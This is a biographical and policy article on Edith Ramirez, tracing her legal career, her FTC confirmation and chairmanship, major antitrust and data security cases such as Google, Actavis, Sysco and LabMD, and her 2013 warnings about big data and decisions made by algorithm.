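# Edith Ramirez: career and priorities from Harvard Law School to the Federal Trade Commission and private practice

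## Law school, litigation and nomination to the FTC, 1989 to 2010

Edith Ramirez is an American lawyer who led the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law and shares civil antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. She was a commissioner from April 5, 2010 to February 9, 2017, and chair from March 4, 2013 to January 25, 2017, according to the FTC's biography of her. As chair, she warned earlier than most officials about companies that used algorithms to judge people.

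Ramirez worked as a litigator for more than fifteen years before joining the FTC. During her chairmanship she still thought of herself as a litigator first, as Edwards reported in *FTC Chair Edith Ramirez Sounds Off On Big Law* (2016). After leaving the FTC, she returned to private practice at Hogan Lovells.

### Harvard, a clerkship and Gibson Dunn

Ramirez earned a history degree from Harvard-Radcliffe College in 1989 and a law degree from Harvard Law School in 1992, both with honors. From 1990 to 1992 she was an editor of the student-run *Harvard Law Review*, long a route to good clerkships. She met Barack Obama there, according to a later Harvard Law School profile, and her time on the journal overlapped with his term as its first black president. She wrote a student book review for the journal about theories of punishment, published in March 1991. It was the only publication she listed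 when the Senate asked her in 2009 for everything she had published.

Most of the record of Ramirez's early career comes from the questionnaire and résumé she gave senators, which appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nominations to the Department of Transportation, the Department of Commerce* (2010). After law school, she clerked for a year for Judge Alfred T. Goodwin of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. She researched the issues in pending cases, wrote memoranda to brief the judge before argument, and drafted opinions.

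From 1993 to 1996 she was an associate at Gibson, Dunn & Crutcher, a large Los Angeles law firm. She worked on business disputes involving professional negligence, breach of contract, securities and real estate, and coordinated the firm's pro bono work.

### Quinn Emanuel and the Barbie photographs

Her main years as a litigator were at Quinn Emanuel, also in Los Angeles, from 1997 until she left for the FTC. Much of her work was intellectual property litigation over copyrights, which cover creative works, and trademarks, which cover the names and signs that identify a product's maker. She also handled antitrust claims, where one company accuses another of suppressing competition, and unfair competition claims, where the accusation is often that a rival misleads customers or trades on someone else's name. She represented plaintiffs and defendants, sometimes on appeal, and supervised the associates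 in the firm's intellectual property and entertainment group.

Ramirez's clients included the toy maker Mattel, the Walt Disney Company and the weapons maker Northrop Grumman, according to Harvard Law School's report of her move to Washington. When the FTC announced her swearing-in, it credited her with successes in intellectual property, antitrust and unfair competition but gave no examples. Mattel fared badly in one published appeal that lists her name.

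The case concerned "Food Chain Barbie", a series of photographs by the artist Tom Forsythe, of Kanab, Utah. The photographs showed Barbie in absurd and sometimes sexualized poses, usually with kitchen appliances, and Forsythe said they criticized the objectification of women, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Mattel Inc. v. Walking Mountain Prods*. Mattel sued him in August 1999 for copyright and trademark infringement. The San Francisco law firm Howard Rice and the Southern California branch of the American Civil Liberties Union defended him, according to the ACLU's *In First Amendment Victory, Appeals Court Nixes Mattel's Attempt*. He won in the trial court, and Mattel appealed.

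The appeal was mainly about fair use, which sometimes lets people use a copyrighted work without permission, for instance to criticize or parody it. Courts consider, among other things, whether the new work changes the meaning of the old one and whether it reduces the owner's sales. On December 29, 2003, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Forsythe on both points, finding that his photographs were highly transformative parodies with no discernible effect on the market for Mattel's own spin-offs, according to FindLaw's *Mattel Inc. v. Walking Mountain Prod* (2003). Mattel also objected to his use of Barbie's "trade dress", the distinctive look by which buyers recognize a product, but that claim failed because people need to be able to show the doll to comment on it.

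The trial court denied Forsythe's request for $1.6 million in legal fees. The appeals court reversed that decision, the ACLU of Southern California reported. Mattel was eventually ordered to pay $1.8 million, according to MDWiki's *Mattel Inc. v. Walking Mountain Prods*.

Ramirez had a supporting role in *Mattel Inc. v. Walking Mountain Productions* (2003). The opinion, as it appears on vLex, lists her among four Quinn Emanuel lawyers, and Adrian Pruetz argued the case. The firm was evidently acting for Mattel, since Howard Rice and the ACLU were on the artist's side and Mattel was a client of Ramirez's. The list doesn't show who wrote which argument, and the case isn't evidence of her own views on parody, because litigators argue the case the client has. It is a fair sample of her practice, in which she helped large companies try to enforce their rights.

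### The utility board and the Obama campaign

While representing corporate clients, Ramirez also sat on the boards of local organizations. From 1995 to 2003 she was on the board of the Los Angeles Center for Law and Justice, which gives legal help to low-income residents of the city's east and northeast, and she served at various times as its president and vice president. In 1998 she joined the local board of Volunteers of America, a social service charity.

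In 2004 the mayor appointed Ramirez to a panel that issued, suspended and revoked police permits for local businesses. A year later she joined the five-member board that runs Los Angeles's Department of Water and Power, and served as its vice president. No other American city owned a larger utility. The department served about 4 million residents and commercial customers, employed nearly 9,000 people and had a budget of more than $4 billion. Ramirez later cited this job to the senators as evidence that she could help run a public agency. The comparison is reasonable, because at both the department and the FTC five appointees set policy for a large professional staff.

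Ramirez gave $500 to Obama's Illinois campaign in 2004. During his presidential primary campaign, she was deputy political director in California and director of Latino outreach. She sought endorsements from elected officials, organizations and community leaders, and worked to widen his support among Latino voters. For the general election, she moved to constituency outreach and voter protection. She also sat on the campaign's immigration policy committee.

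### What the FTC is and what it can do

Five commissioners head the FTC. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them for seven-year terms. The terms end in different years, so a new president inherits most of the commission from the last one. No more than three commissioners may belong to the same party. The president also chooses which commissioner is chair and can change the chair at any time.

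The FTC chair supervises the staff, divides up the work and controls the spending, so in practice the chair decides which investigations get people and time. The other commissioners must approve the chair's appointments to head the main bureaus. Suing a company, accepting a settlement or adopting a rule takes a majority vote, in which the chair has one vote like every other commissioner.

When Ramirez served on the FTC, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a commissioner who held Ramirez's former seat, without cause in March 2025, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. The Supreme Court upheld the firing by six votes to three on June 29, 2026, ending that protection. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules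 “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) summarizes the ruling as holding that Congress may not limit the president's power to remove members of such agencies.

Much of the agency's work rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices and unfair methods of competition. The wording is broad, and over the decades the FTC and the courts have defined each part more precisely.

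A deceptive practice is a false or misleading claim, or an omission, about something that matters to consumers. It can be deceptive even if the company did not mean to deceive anyone. The photo-sharing app Snapchat, for example, promised that images would "self-destruct" within seconds of being opened, but the FTC alleged that recipients had several ways to keep them.

A practice can be unfair without involving a lie. The FTC has to show that the conduct causes or threatens substantial harm, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the harm, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Suppose a shopper gives a website a card number, the website passes it to another firm, and that firm charges the card without permission. The shopper loses money and could not have foreseen the charge, and nobody gains except the firm.

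The ban on unfair methods of competition is the antitrust part of Section 5. It covers what the other antitrust laws forbid and some conduct beyond them. If one company proposes to a rival that they both raise prices and the rival refuses, there is no price-fixing agreement to prosecute, but the FTC can still treat the invitation as an unfair method of competition.

Most of these cases end before trial in a consent order, a binding settlement in which the company accepts obligations, usually without admitting that it broke the law. In 2004 the FTC alleged that Gateway Learning, an education company, had sold customers' information after promising not to. Gateway settled, gave up some of its profits and accepted restrictions for 20 years. The long duration matters because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek civil penalties once a company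 breaks an order.

### The Senate hearing and confirmation

Obama nominated Ramirez on November 17, 2009, and paired her with Julie Brill, who had spent about 20 years in state attorneys general's offices and had a reputation in privacy law. They were to replace Deborah Platt Majoras, a former chair who had left in March 2008, and Pamela Jones Harbour, whose term had ended in September 2009 (Morgan Lewis, *Senate Committee Approves Nomination of Julie Brill and Edith Ramirez*, 2010). Ramirez got the Majoras seat. Its seven-year term had started on September 26, 2008 (Congressional Record, 2009), so well under six years of it remained when she arrived. She stayed on after it ended, as she was allowed to do until a successor took over.

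Ramirez was an outsider compared with Brill. The Benton Institute's *Senate Commerce Committee approves two Obama nominees for FTC* described her as "a virtual unknown" in Washington and noted that she had known Obama in law school.

The questioning at the December 15, 2009 hearing was light. The committee considered five nominees in 85 minutes and spent a good part of that time on texting while driving, because one of them had been nominated to run the highway safety agency. In her statement, Ramirez said the FTC's duty to fight deceptive and unfair practices and foster competition had "never been greater". She named financial services, health care, energy and technology as the areas that most affected ordinary people.

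Her questionnaire is more specific. Asked for the top challenges facing the agency, she first listed the mismatch between its small size and its very large remit, then the need to work with the Justice Department, state attorneys general and foreign authorities, and then online fraud from abroad, which the FTC had only limited means to stop. She did not list privacy or what companies might infer from the data they hold, though both became central subjects of her chairmanship.

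Kay Bailey Hutchison, the committee's senior Republican, raised the sharpest policy issue, her concern about giving the FTC more power to write rules. Most federal agencies can adopt a rule by publishing a draft, taking comments and issuing a final version, but the FTC usually has to follow a slower procedure under Section 18 of its Act. Ramirez told Hutchison that there were "strong arguments" for a more streamlined process, but that concerns about it were legitimate given how much of the economy the agency covers. She similarly wrote to Senator Bill Nelson that the slow procedure made it hard to respond to new business practices, but that the FTC had to use its power judiciously and consider the costs. She committed herself to neither position, but nominees rarely do, so her answers are weak evidence of her views. The slow procedure left the agency relying heavily on individual cases and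 published guidance.

When the committee's chairman, John D. Rockefeller IV, asked how she would decide a close call on regulation, Ramirez said she would weigh a rule's benefits against its burdens on business and its effect on the market, and that consumer welfare would count "very heavily". Senator George LeMieux asked what consumer protection work she had done, and she pointed to her years with legal services organizations. That answer was slightly thin, since sitting on the board of a legal aid group is not the same as bringing consumer cases. Her professional experience fitted the FTC's antitrust work better.

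Ramirez told Senator Mark Begich that most Americans knew little about the FTC and that changing this was a priority. She planned to do so through community organizations. As chair, she followed through by starting the "Every Community Initiative", which focused the agency's efforts on the groups that fraud affected most.

In her other written answers, Ramirez said the recession had left people exposed to foreclosure-rescue, credit-repair and debt-settlement scams, and that the FTC should choose the cases that would deter the most wrongdoing. Begich also asked about European antitrust action against American technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Intel, in which he saw a trend toward "managed competition". Ramirez proposed a "respectful dialogue" with foreign authorities and did not address the criticism of Europe.

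The committee approved both nominees two days after the hearing, and the full Senate confirmed them unanimously on March 3, 2010. Kelley Drye's *Ramirez and Brill Confirmed as FTC Commissioners* pointed out that Ramirez, a Democrat, was replacing a Republican and that Brill was replacing an independent. This was lawful because the limit on members from one party applies to the commission as a whole, not to particular seats. The confirmations gave Democrats a three-to-two majority on the FTC, where the Democratic chairman, Jon Leibowitz, had been serving with two Republicans.

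## Competition, fraud and data security cases, 2010 to 2017

### The Google search investigation

Ramirez's largest case as a commissioner was an investigation of Google, which ended with the FTC mostly deciding not to act. In 2011 the agency began to examine whether Google was using its dominance of internet search to hold back competitors. The staff reviewed more than nine million pages of documents, questioned Google executives and worked with five state attorneys general.

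The main allegation was "search bias". Google ran a general search engine but also offered specialized services, such as shopping and local listings, that competed with "vertical" websites like Yelp. Some of those websites complained that Google displayed its own services in a prominent box and changed its ranking formula to push them down. The complaints were partly true. According to the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding Google’s Search Practices* (2013), Google had moved all but one or two comparison sites off the first page of results for shopping searches, and the demoted sites lost a lot of traffic.

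The legal question was whether Google had made the changes mainly to shut out competitors or to improve its results. The commissioners decided that it was mainly to improve results. Google had tested the changes and demoted its own content when it made the results worse, click data suggested that users benefited, and competing search engines had adopted similar designs. On January 3, 2013, all five commissioners, including Ramirez, voted to close this part of the investigation.

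The staff had also examined "scraping", in which Google allegedly copied reviews and ratings from other websites and threatened to drop the sites from its results if they protested. Another complaint concerned contract terms that made it harder for advertisers to run campaigns on Google and a competing platform at once. Google promised in a letter to change both practices. The FTC took no action over agreements that made Google the exclusive search engine on some computers and phones. In a separate consent order, which Ramirez supported in a 4–1 vote, Google agreed not to seek injunctions over certain essential wireless patents against companies willing to pay for a license.

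Ramirez shared the other Democrats' strong concerns about scraping but did not join them on the advertising terms. She also objected to "the form of the commitments". The statement gives no reason, but it was probably that Google had made them in a letter. A company could face a penalty of up to $16,000 per violation for breaking a consent order, but no such penalty applied to commitments made in a letter. Ramirez was content with the outcome overall, and Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* (2013) reported that she soon afterwards called it "a perfect example" of the agency's evidence-based approach.

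In 2015 the agency accidentally released part of a staff memo on the case. Ramirez, Brill and the Republican commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen responded that the decision on search had followed the recommendations of the agency's competition lawyers, economists and general counsel. They added that Google's commitments dealt with "certain of" the other practices that had worried some staff attorneys (FTC, 2015). The commitments did not cover the phone contracts.

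Politico's reporting in March 2021 centered on those contracts and drew on 312 pages of internal memos. The staff lawyers had urged the commissioners to sue over Google's exclusive deals with Apple and the major wireless carriers. The commissioners refused because they considered mobile search a small part of the market, according to EPIC's *Records Show FTC Botched Google Antitrust Investigation* (2021). Politico also reported that Ramirez had joined two Republican commissioners in opposing charges, giving opponents a majority on the five-member commission.

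The memos support the decision on search bias. Manne and Auer (2021) point out in *The FTC Did Not ‘Fumble the Future’ in Its Google Search Investigation* that the lawyers called it a "close call" but advised against suing, because the case law was unfavorable and Google could show that the changes helped users. The FTC economist Ken Heyer doubted that any remedy would be both effective and proportionate. European regulators acted in 2017 on Google's treatment of its own shopping service, but Wolters Kluwer's *Revisiting FTC’s 2013 Google Decision* notes that it is not obvious their remedies worked.

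The decision on the phone contracts is harder to defend. The agency's economists had expected people to keep searching mainly on computers, but by 2021 about 62% of searches came from phones and tablets, nearly all of which used Google by default. Manne and Auer, however, argue that bidding to be the default search engine is a form of competition, that Google's payments helped make phones cheaper, and that Apple chose Google largely because customers preferred it.

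Manne and Auer reply that everyone, including the lawyers, mispredicts fast-moving markets, and that uncertainty is a reason for restraint. Uncertainty justifies restraint only if wrongly suing does more damage than wrongly declining to sue. Declining was risky here because the contracts made Google the default just as people were moving to phones. Luu, who works in the technology industry, found that the officials who argued for closing the case repeatedly misunderstood the industry. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, largely through default contracts like these. He had a decade more evidence than the commissioners, but his ruling supports the staff lawyers' view.

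### Selection as chair

On February 28, 2013, the White House announced that Ramirez would succeed Jon Leibowitz as chair. Many observers had expected Brill, who was known as an aggressive consumer advocate and was widely believed to want the job, according to The Hill's *Obama picks Edith Ramirez to lead FTC*. According to Dayanim's *Obama Chooses Ramirez for FTC Chair* (2013), some considered Ramirez the more moderate choice, and she was known for preferring self-regulation by companies to government regulation. As a commissioner she had voted with the majority "almost without exception", according to Ad Law Access' *President Obama To Designate Edith Ramirez as Chairman of the FTC* (2013). Her views in those years are therefore hard to separate from her colleagues'.

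Leibowitz's departure left two Democrats and two Republicans on the commission, so Ramirez at first needed a Republican vote for every enforcement action. Jones Day predicted a more cautious antitrust policy, with more attention to technology and patents and less to health care, but drug makers and hospital mergers remained among the agency's main targets. Ramirez also chose her own bureau heads. According to the FTC, she hired Deborah Feinstein, who had led the antitrust group at the law firm Arnold & Porter, to run the Bureau of Competition.

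### Paying a competitor to wait

Ramirez's first major victory as chair was *FTC v. Actavis*, a case she had inherited. The FTC had sued over the testosterone gel AndroGel in 2009, and the Supreme Court ruled in June 2013, three months after she took over.

The case was about "pay-for-delay" deals. A competitor wants to sell a cheaper generic copy of a patented drug and argues that the patent is invalid or does not cover its product. The patent holder sues, then settles by paying the competitor to keep its generic off the market for some years, the reverse of the usual settlement, in which the defendant pays the plaintiff.

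Suppose the brand-name company makes a profit of $100 million a year while it is the only seller. If the generic arrives, prices fall, and the brand-name company makes $30 million while the generic company makes $20 million. If the brand-name company instead pays the generic company $40 million a year to wait, both companies double their profits, to $60 million and $40 million. The extra $50 million comes from patients and insurers, who keep paying the old price.

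But if the patent is valid and covers the generic, the patent holder could have kept the generic out anyway, and the deal may not have cost buyers anything. The lower courts had reasoned that a settlement was generally lawful if it kept the generic off the market no longer than the patent would have. In the AndroGel case, Actavis agreed to wait until 2015 to sell its generic, more than five years before the patent expired. In return, the brand-name company, Solvay, paid it an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. The companies said the money was for help marketing the drug, but the FTC alleged that the help was worth far less.

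The Supreme Court ruled for the FTC, five to three. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that a large, unexplained payment can be a sign that the patent holder doubts its patent would survive a trial and is paying to avoid the risk of competition. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, arguing that a patent is a legal right to exclude competitors, so a settlement within its limits should not violate antitrust law.

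The FTC won only part of what it sought. It wanted courts to presume that such payments were illegal, but the Court told lower courts to use the "rule of reason", under which a judge weighs a practice's harm to competition against its benefits. This makes each case slower and more expensive to prove.

Still, the ruling strengthened the agency's position in an older case. In 2008, the FTC had sued Cephalon, the maker of the sleep disorder drug Provigil, for paying four generic companies more than $300 million to stay out of the market until 2012. A court held the main patent invalid in 2011, so the payments had protected a monopoly that might otherwise have ended years earlier. In May 2015, shortly before trial, Cephalon's new owner, Teva, agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement to compensate buyers who had overpaid. Ramirez oversaw the settlement, though she hadn't started either case.

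### Sysco and US Foods

Sysco and US Foods, the two largest US food distributors, announced a merger in December 2013. They supplied restaurants, hotels, hospitals and schools. Under Ramirez's leadership, the FTC voted 3–2 in February 2015 to sue to block the merger. Her vote was essential because the two Republican commissioners opposed the suit.

A merger case often depends on how the court defines the market, because that determines the companies' market share. Sysco and US Foods said they competed with everyone who sold food to restaurants and institutions, including meat or seafood specialists and warehouse stores where restaurant owners shop. In a market that broad, their combined share was modest.

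The FTC defined the market as "broadline" distribution, which means delivering a full range of goods, from frozen meat to napkins, often and reliably. To test a definition like this, economists imagine that one company controls every broadline distributor and ask whether it could profitably raise prices by a small amount, usually about 5%. If enough customers would switch to specialists and warehouse stores to make the increase unprofitable, the definition is too narrow. The FTC argued that most would not switch, because a hospital or a hotel would have to manage many suppliers and deliveries instead of one.

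The FTC then identified a narrower market for customers with sites across the country. A national hotel chain or a company that runs many cafeterias often wants one contract, with the same products and prices everywhere. Sysco and US Foods were the only two distributors with truly national networks, and the FTC put their combined share of this market at about 75%. It also alleged harm in 32 local markets.

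Judge Amit Mehta accepted the main parts of this analysis in June 2015 and issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked the merger while the FTC's own proceedings continued. Under antitrust law, shares this high create a presumption that a merger will harm competition, and the companies then have to rebut it. They mainly answered with a plan to sell 11 US Foods warehouses to a smaller distributor, Performance Food Group. Mehta found that the buyer would still be much weaker than US Foods and could not replace the competition the merger would remove. The companies abandoned the deal within days.

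### The 2015 statement on unfair methods of competition

Actavis and Sysco both involved established antitrust law. In August 2015, Ramirez took up the question, left open by previous chairs, of when the FTC should use Section 5 against conduct that the other antitrust laws do not reach. Congress banned "unfair methods of competition" in 1914 without defining them, and around 1980 federal appeals courts rejected three attempts by the agency to apply the ban without relying on another antitrust law.

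The Commission's one-page answer set out three factors, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026) summarizes. The agency would be guided by the aim of the antitrust laws, which it described as promoting consumer welfare. It would ask whether a practice harmed or was likely to harm competition, taking into account efficiencies and business reasons, in a framework similar to the rule of reason. It would be less likely to use Section 5 alone if the older antitrust laws were enough to deal with the harm.

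Ramirez told Harvard Law School that she was glad to have built consensus for a "broad, flexible" approach instead of a prescriptive code. There is a good argument for flexibility, because companies can design their conduct around a fixed list of forbidden practices. But three general factors also leave the agency wide discretion.

Ohlhausen, the only dissenter, supported the underlying antitrust principles but objected that, without examples of lawful and unlawful conduct, businesses were "left guessing" whether the agency might revive its old theories. She also asked how a framework "similar to" the rule of reason would differ from the rule itself, which the statement did not explain. Her criticism of the statement as guidance for businesses was fair. The statement still had some value as a limit on the agency, because it tied Section 5 to harm to competition and left out broader social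 aims.

Later cases did little to show which view was right. The Chamber, a business lobby, writes that the FTC brought no standalone cases relying on the statement, though its footnotes list three later cases, from December 2015 to August 2016, about companies that invited competitors to collude. The FTC had already been bringing cases of that kind for years, so they are little evidence of how it would have applied the three factors to a new kind of case.

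In July 2021 a new Democratic majority under Lina Khan withdrew the statement as too restrictive. Its 16-page replacement, issued in November 2022, dropped the rule of reason and covered conduct that is "coercive" or "exploitative". The replacement was still in force in April 2026, although control of the agency had changed again. Ferguson (2026) said in *Prepared Remarks of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that the meaning of "unfair" competition "continues to bedevil the Commission, courts, and businesses".

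The Chamber now wants the agency to issue guidance on one practice at a time, which is close to what Ohlhausen asked for in 2015. Commissioner Mark Meador wants the FTC to use its standalone power more, according to Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority*. Support for a broad reading of Section 5 therefore now extends beyond Democrats.

### Wyndham, LabMD and data security

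The FTC's data security program dates from the early 2000s, and until the 2010s companies accused of lax security had always settled. The hotel group Wyndham and the medical laboratory LabMD were the first two to fight the agency's claims. Grande (2017), in *Ramirez Leaves An FTC Ready To Lead Privacy Enforcement*, reported that lawyers who followed the agency thought Ramirez's litigation background may have made her more willing to press these cases in court.

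The FTC sued the hotel company Wyndham in June 2012, when Ramirez was a commissioner. Hackers had broken into the company's systems three times in less than two years and taken the card details of more than 600,000 customers. The first breach exposed about half a million card accounts. According to the FTC, Wyndham had allowed its hotels to store card numbers in readable text, used easily guessed passwords, and failed to put firewalls between the hotels' systems and its own network.

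The agency argued that Wyndham's weak data security was an unfair practice, and the facts fit each part of the legal test. The harm was substantial, because the thefts led to more than $10 million in fraudulent charges. Guests could not reasonably avoid it, because they had no way to inspect a hotel's network before handing over a card. The only benefit of the weak security was the money Wyndham saved by not taking fairly ordinary precautions.

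Wyndham replied that it was a victim of crime, that Congress had never given the FTC power over data security, and that the agency had not told companies what security they needed. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, rejected these arguments in August 2015. It held that a company can share responsibility for a foreseeable harm even if criminals cause it directly. It also held that Wyndham had fair notice, because the legal test weighs likely harm to customers against the cost of better security, and Wyndham should have known after the second breach that its security could fail that test.

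The court upheld the FTC's authority to sue over data security, but it didn't decide whether Wyndham had broken the law, because the case had not reached trial. Wyndham settled that December and accepted 20 years of security obligations, with no fine.

Ramirez was much more directly responsible for the LabMD case. In 2008 a security company found a LabMD file on a public file-sharing network, where an employee's music-sharing program had exposed it. The file held personal details of about 9,300 patients, including Social Security numbers and codes for medical tests. The FTC filed its complaint in August 2013, after Ramirez became chair. Its own administrative judge dismissed the complaint in 2015 because the staff had not proved that anyone had suffered harm or was likely to.

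The commissioners unanimously reversed him in July 2016, and Ramirez wrote the opinion. She reasoned that exposing sensitive medical information is a substantial harm in itself, and that a practice can be "likely" to cause harm if the possible harm is very large, even when its probability is low. The Commission ordered LabMD, which had already stopped operating, to set up a comprehensive and reasonable security program.

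In June 2018, after Ramirez had left the FTC, the Eleventh Circuit appeals court in Atlanta vacated that order. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's lax security was unfair, but objected that the order did not tell the company to stop doing anything specific. It required "reasonable" security, and a court cannot fairly punish a company for breaking an order if nobody can say in advance what it requires.

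The first appeals court ruled on whether the FTC could bring a data security case and the second, in LabMD, on what it could order, so the two rulings did not directly contradict each other. But the LabMD ruling exposed a weakness in the agency's use of flexible standards in its orders. Such standards are useful in a law that has to cover many industries but much less useful in an order addressed to one company. The FTC later wrote more specific requirements into its data security orders.

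### Refunds, AMG Capital and the totals

In 2016, late in Ramirez's chairmanship, the FTC settled two consumer protection cases against well-known companies and won a third in court. Volkswagen agreed to a settlement of about $10 billion to compensate buyers of its "clean diesel" cars, which it had designed to cheat emissions tests. Herbalife, which sells nutrition products through independent distributors, agreed to pay $200 million and change its business. The FTC alleged that it had misled people about how much they could earn. Amazon lost the third case, which was over in-app charges that children had run up without their parents' permission.

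The agency could not win such sums on the same basis today. For decades it recovered money for consumers through Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, as Meador (2025) explained in a speech. That section lets the FTC ask a federal court for an injunction, and courts had accepted that they could also order refunds. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lender, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the section does not authorize courts to order such refunds.

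The FTC can still obtain refunds in some consumer protection cases by other, often slower routes, and companies can still agree to pay in a settlement. The loss is more serious in antitrust cases because, as Ferguson noted, the federal government now generally cannot recover money for people harmed by a violation. A company in Cephalon's position would have much less reason to pay $1.2 billion.

When Ramirez announced her resignation, the FTC credited her chairmanship with nearly 400 consumer protection actions and about 100 competition actions. These are the agency's own figures, and they count a small fraud case the same as the Volkswagen settlement. The FTC's biography of her gives an older figure of over 200. Marc Roth, a former FTC attorney, told Grande that the agency brought more privacy and data security cases under Ramirez than under any other chair.

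Ramirez (2017) said in *Farewell Remarks of FTC Chairwoman Edith Ramirez* that "most of what we do today can be traced back" to earlier initiatives. She credited Robert Pitofsky, chair in the late 1990s, with the first pay-for-delay cases, and his successor, Timothy Muris, with firmly establishing the data security program.

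## Her position on big data and decisions made by algorithm, 2013 to 2016

Ramirez set out her views on data most fully in a keynote speech in Aspen, Colorado, on August 19, 2013, five months into her chairmanship. The speech, *The Privacy Challenges of Big Data* (Ramirez, 2013), dealt with "big data", the practice of collecting very large data sets and analyzing them to find patterns and make predictions. She welcomed much of it. She expected cheaper and better health care, more precise weather and crop forecasts and more efficient industry, and she pointed out that many uses involve no personal data. Ramirez, who grew up in a California beach town, compared the FTC to a lifeguard who keeps people from getting hurt without spoiling their fun.

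She rejected the idea that the law had fallen behind technology. She thought the dangers and their solutions were familiar, though the dangers were on a larger scale. She then described five risks.

### Collection, choice, breaches and profiling

The first risk was indiscriminate collection. Under Ramirez's "First Commandment of data hygiene", companies should not collect or keep personal information that they don't need for an identified purpose. She was answering enthusiasts who compared data to the coal and iron ore of the Industrial Revolution and thought there could never be too much of it. She added that some data is unreliable and that old data is "of little value", giving the example of her own law school searches on an obscure rule of property law. Her point about old data doesn't generalize well, since lenders have long used years of old payment records to predict repayment.

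The second risk was that people would lose any real say over their data. Ramirez said that some advocates of big data argued that offering choices had become difficult and that more data was always better. They wanted privacy protection to focus on how companies use data rather than on what they collect. Under that approach, a store could record everything a customer bought, but a rule might stop it from selling the list to a health insurer.

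Ramirez thought this reversed how privacy protection should work. Companies assemble big data from pieces of personal information, such as a medical treatment, a purchase or a location, and people usually hand over each piece for one purpose. A borrower who gives a lender financial details for a mortgage has agreed to that use, but hardly anyone asks the borrower whether the details may also go into a larger profile.

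She accepted that limits on the use of data are sometimes appropriate, and cited laws that restrict the use of genetic information and campaign donation records. But she thought they could not replace limits on collection, because a company cannot misuse information it never had, and punishing misuse does little for someone whose private information has already been exposed. Misuse is also hard to trace. The phone carrier, apps, advertising networks and analytics companies can all access a phone's data, so investigators may never learn which one misused it.

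This argument is strong when the harm is exposure but weaker when the harm comes from inference. *Big Data*, which the FTC published in 2016 during her chairmanship, cites researchers who pointed out that companies can study people who share their data and then draw conclusions about similar people who refused. Limiting collection does not help someone who has already declined to share anything, though limiting use might.

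The third risk was data breaches. Ramirez said that a breach of a large database can do far more harm than a breach of a small one, and that a large database is a more attractive target. By then the FTC had brought more than 40 data security cases, including the one against Wyndham. She repeated the agency's request that Congress let it seek civil penalties from companies with poor security.

The fourth was hidden profiling, mainly by data brokers, companies that gather information about people from many sources and sell the information or profiles based on it. Most people know nothing about these companies, so they cannot object to what a profile contains. The FTC had asked brokers to create a common website where people could see the information held about them, and it supported a law that would let people dispute or suppress that information.

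### Data determinism

Ramirez called the fifth risk "data determinism", by which she meant that companies would judge people by inferences and correlations instead of by facts about them. An algorithm might mark someone as a poor credit risk, or as an unsuitable employee or student, because similar people have done badly, even if that person has done nothing wrong and never will.

Ramirez saw why companies would accept this. A sound algorithm will usually lead them to the right decision, and they may be able to tolerate a mistake in one of every ten or hundred cases. With a million applicants, a model that errs once in a hundred cases misjudges 10,000 people, and one that errs once in ten misjudges 100,000. Ramirez said the result may feel like "arbitrariness-by-algorithm" to each of those people.

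The error rate among the people a company rejects can be much higher than the overall error rate. Suppose 50,000 of the million applicants would fail to repay a loan, and the model is wrong about 1% of the good borrowers and 1% of the bad ones. It rejects 49,500 people correctly and 9,500 wrongly. Although the model is 99% accurate, about one in six of the people it rejects would have repaid.

Ramirez thought data-driven decisions might be "an important step forward", since people also decide badly when they lack information, use poor tools or are biased. Her conditions for using algorithms were transparency, meaningful oversight and a procedure for correcting decisions about people whom an algorithm had wrongly categorized. At the very least, she thought companies had to make sure they were not accidentally sorting people by race, ethnic background, gender or sexual orientation.

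### Her remedies

Most of the remedies in the speech came from a privacy report the FTC published in March 2012, before she was chair. "Privacy by design" means dealing with privacy while a product is in development. Engineers should ask whether their security suits the sensitivity of the data, whether their correlations are reliable, and whether the planned use could cause financial loss, damage to reputation or unlawful discrimination. "Simplified choice" means telling people who is collecting their data and why, and giving them easy ways to refuse. Ramirez wanted a workable "Do Not Track" option for web browsing.

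She considered transparency part of the answer to every risk. She also recommended de-identification, the removal of details that tie data to a person. Because people can sometimes still be identified from the remaining data, the FTC wanted companies to promise publicly not to try, and to hold anyone who received the data to the same condition. She also renewed the agency's call for Congress to pass a general privacy law.

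These remedies suit the first four risks better than data determinism. Asking whether a correlation is reliable would help. But Ramirez had just said that wrongly rejected applicants needed a way to challenge decisions, and she proposed no specific one beyond the credit reporting law, which already gave people rights of access and correction in some fields.

### From the speech to the 2016 report

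In December 2012, before Ramirez became chair, the FTC ordered nine data brokers to explain where they got their information, how they used it, and whether people could see it, correct it or stop its sale. It published the results in May 2014 as *Data Brokers: A Call for Transparency and Accountability*. According to the FTC, some brokers stored billions of pieces of data covering nearly every American consumer, and information people had provided to make a payment could be used for marketing or risk assessment. The study concentrated on how brokers collected, combined and analyzed data, while the FTC's later work examined how companies used it.

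In March 2014, the FTC held a seminar on new kinds of consumer scores. On September 15 it followed with a public workshop in Washington, "Big Data: A Tool for Inclusion or Exclusion?", on how big data affects low-income and underserved people. Academics, officials, consumer advocates, lawyers and industry representatives sat on four panels, which covered current uses, possible future uses, the law and good practice. The agency also received 65 written comments.

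The participants disagreed about how new the problems were. Some warned that errors and biases could enter at every stage, from choosing the data to acting on the results. Others thought the worries were overstated, since any statistical analysis has the same problems. They also discussed using rent payments to calculate credit scores for people with no credit history. This could help many of them get loans, but tenants may lawfully withhold rent when a landlord fails to provide heat, so a missed payment does not always mean someone is a bad credit risk.

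In March 2015, the FTC set up an Office of Technology Research and Investigation inside its Bureau of Consumer Protection. The office gave the agency's lawyers in-house technical researchers, whose subjects included the transparency of algorithms.

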